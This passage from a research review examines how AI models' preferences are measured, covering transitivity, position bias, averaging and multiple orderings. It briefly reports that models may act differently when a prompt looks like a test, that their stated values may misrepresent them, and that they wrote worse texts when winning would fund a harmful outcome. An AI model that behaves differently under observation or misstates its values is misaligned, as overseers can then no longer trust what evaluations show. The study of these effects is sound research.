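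Random answers would rarely produce these results, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 answers are transitive. But a transitive pattern can also come from a preference for a position. If the descriptions always appear in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first of each pair will produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and reversing the sequence will reverse the ranking. Something similar may have happened in Grok's fourth block, where the reversal moved physical care from first place to sixth and almost inverted the whole ranking.

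Reversing the presentation changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of the 30 blocks (six for each model). GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with three of its six blocks unchanged. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* credits the method of *Utility Engineering* with 97% consistency when two options swap places. The two results are closer than they look, because one changed answer can be enough for a block to count as changed. If changes on different pairs were independent, all 21 answers would stay the same in 53% of blocks at 97% consistency, and a consistency of about 91% would be enough to produce changes in 26 of 30 blocks. The comparisons here were also harder, because each block compared violations of similar severity.

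The study has several limits. The models answered without reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues note that models allowed to elaborate first have reached different conclusions. They also had to exclude models that don't provide token probabilities, such as Claude. Human raters judged the physical care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every block, so a model that ranks care above loyalty may be responding to the severity of the examples rather than to the principle.

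### Order created by averaging

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choice probabilities over its 12 sets, as many studies do. For four of the five models, the averages fitted both a single order and a mixture of orders. Physical care ranked first and loyalty last for all four, as for most people in the earlier human study. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the order from the averages matched none of the model's 12 sets. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of orders, although none of its 12 sets did.

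In the earlier example with questions about work and family, the averages also fit both a single order and a mixture of orders, although neither set of answers fits a single order or a mixture. Averaging can produce a fit to a mixture that the separate sets lack. If every set already fits a mixture, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture.

Mazeika and colleagues deliberately average over presentation orders. They argue that a model that always answers "A" when it has no preference is expressing indifference, which the average correctly records as 50%. In support, they found that averaging makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better. This is reasonable evidence for close comparisons, but averaging could also improve predictions by smoothing away real inconsistencies. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) excluded a DeepSeek model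 from a comparison because its answers were so strongly tied to one position.

Averaging also complicates the comparison with people. Everyone in the earlier human study passed both tests, but researchers can estimate a person's choice probabilities only by pooling many answers, so averaging may explain some of people's apparent consistency too. The fair comparison is therefore with the models' averaged choices, which make most of the models look much like people.

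### One order or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model contradicts itself because it switches between several orderings. They asked seven open-weight models (whose parameters are public) to compare 50 items on each of four tasks, which covered jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

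The researchers first tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. If the noise is equally large for every item, a language model that picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time must pick x over z at least 90% of the time. The language models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and presentation order stayed the same. This rules out the Thurstonian model with equal variances. It doesn't rule out a single ranking with more noise on some pairs than on others, because a language model that picks x over z only 60% of the time still ranks x first.

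Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orders. It usually predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single order, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine dilemmas and half-lives. Fitting GPT-OSS 20B's choices on the dilemmas took the equivalent of 3.9 equally common orders, while fitting Gemma 4 31B's took only one, which protected children and pregnant women. This result doesn't contradict Wasson and colleagues, who required an exact fit, because a mixture can improve predictions without fitting exactly.

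It also took several orders to describe the models' choices on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its orders and 41st in its most common one. Chawla and colleagues interpret several orders as a plurality of values in moral tasks and as confusion in factual ones. But the statistical pattern is the same in both, so the choices alone can't justify the different interpretations. They acknowledge that they have no independent check on the orders they found, and that noise correlated across items could produce similar results.

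### Preferences without effort

If a person strongly prefers one charity to another, we might expect her to work harder for a prize that goes to the charity she prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices correctly.

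They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in the model's own ranking. Other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the prize:

| Comparison | Texts written under the first condition judged better |
|---|---|
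| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for more effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the preferred prize made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for more effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could do better. Harmful prizes led to worse texts, which indicates that the models did not simply ignore the prize. These results suggest that the utilities describe how the models answer questions about outcomes, but not what affects their effort.

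The utilities can still help predict behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Chiu and colleagues report that the rankings from their dilemmas helped predict how models behaved on HarmBench, a separate test that uses harmful requests. Models' preferences may carry over to their other judgements more easily than to the effort they put into tasks.

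### What is easier than with people

Researchers can ask a model as many questions as they can afford. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 queries. Researchers can also ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and change a single word while keeping everything else the same. Repeating a question reduces sampling error but doesn't remove bias caused by its wording.

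Researchers can also run strict tests because they fully control the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between assets that differed only in expected return and risk. Their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and a single number for risk aversion summarized them. In open-weight models, the researchers could read the utility signal directly instead of inferring it from choices. But two numbers are much easier to compare consistently than a cruel joke and a broken promise, so this result provides little evidence about moral values.

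Software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, could provide better evidence than dilemmas because their actions have consequences and inverse reinforcement learning applies to sequences of actions. A researcher can also restart an agent from the same state and change only its surroundings, whereas it is hard to find two people with the same reward in different surroundings. The method would still assume that the agent's priorities stay the same when its surroundings change.

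### Personas and awareness of being tested

That assumption is doubtful because instructions can greatly change a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. One set of parameters can thus produce nearly unrelated value systems, and the ordinary helpful assistant may be just another persona.

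Less obvious changes, such as the language of the question, also matter. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages. Choice probabilities differed between the languages by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six choices flipped. Mazeika and colleagues report high correlations between GPT-4o's utilities in seven languages, but a correlation can stay high when many close choices flip. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) systematically varies the context of 12 conflicts between Schwartz's values. It places each conflict in public, professional and personal scenarios, then assigns the model a role, puts it under time pressure or praises one of the values.

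Researchers have to specify whether they are estimating the values of, for example, the trained parameters, the default assistant, or the assistant with a particular set of instructions. A person behaves differently at work and at home but can usually remember both and answer questions about them, whereas a model generally has no memory of earlier conversations.

A model may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test, much as people change their behaviour because someone is observing them (the Hawthorne effect). Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) study how to measure and steer this in reasoning models. Chiu and colleagues prefer choices to direct questions partly because a capable model's statements may misrepresent its values in some contexts. But a dilemma that begins by telling the model it is an AI system facing a moral conflict also looks like a test.

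### Measured badly, or nothing to measure

One reading of this evidence is that language models have value systems that researchers measure badly. On this view, forced choices make indifference look like preference, position effects add noise, and models are least consistent when they answer without reasoning. This reading fits the low rate of preference cycles in large models and the higher correlation between stated and chosen values when models can give neutral answers. If it is correct, better methods should give similar results, and a ranking estimated from dilemmas in one language should predict an agent's actions in another.

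On the other reading, a model has no value system to measure. It has learned which answers are likely in which contexts, and many of these answers agree because the people who wrote the training data agree. This would explain why a model's choices look orderly in familiar comparisons but depend on presentation in close ones, and why offering a model a prize it prefers doesn't improve its work. If this reading is right, researchers will keep finding new rankings in new contexts, however carefully they measure.

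Wasson and colleagues' results don't settle the matter. Choices that fit no single ranking are evidence against a stable ranking in that setting, but choices that do fit one could come from a process that has nothing to do with morality. People don't provide a clear standard either, since they reverse their preferences when the question changes, and Slovic concluded that they often construct preferences on the spot. If models do this more than people do, an estimate can still be useful for a fixed combination of model, instructions, language and task, provided the researcher tests it on new choices within that combination.
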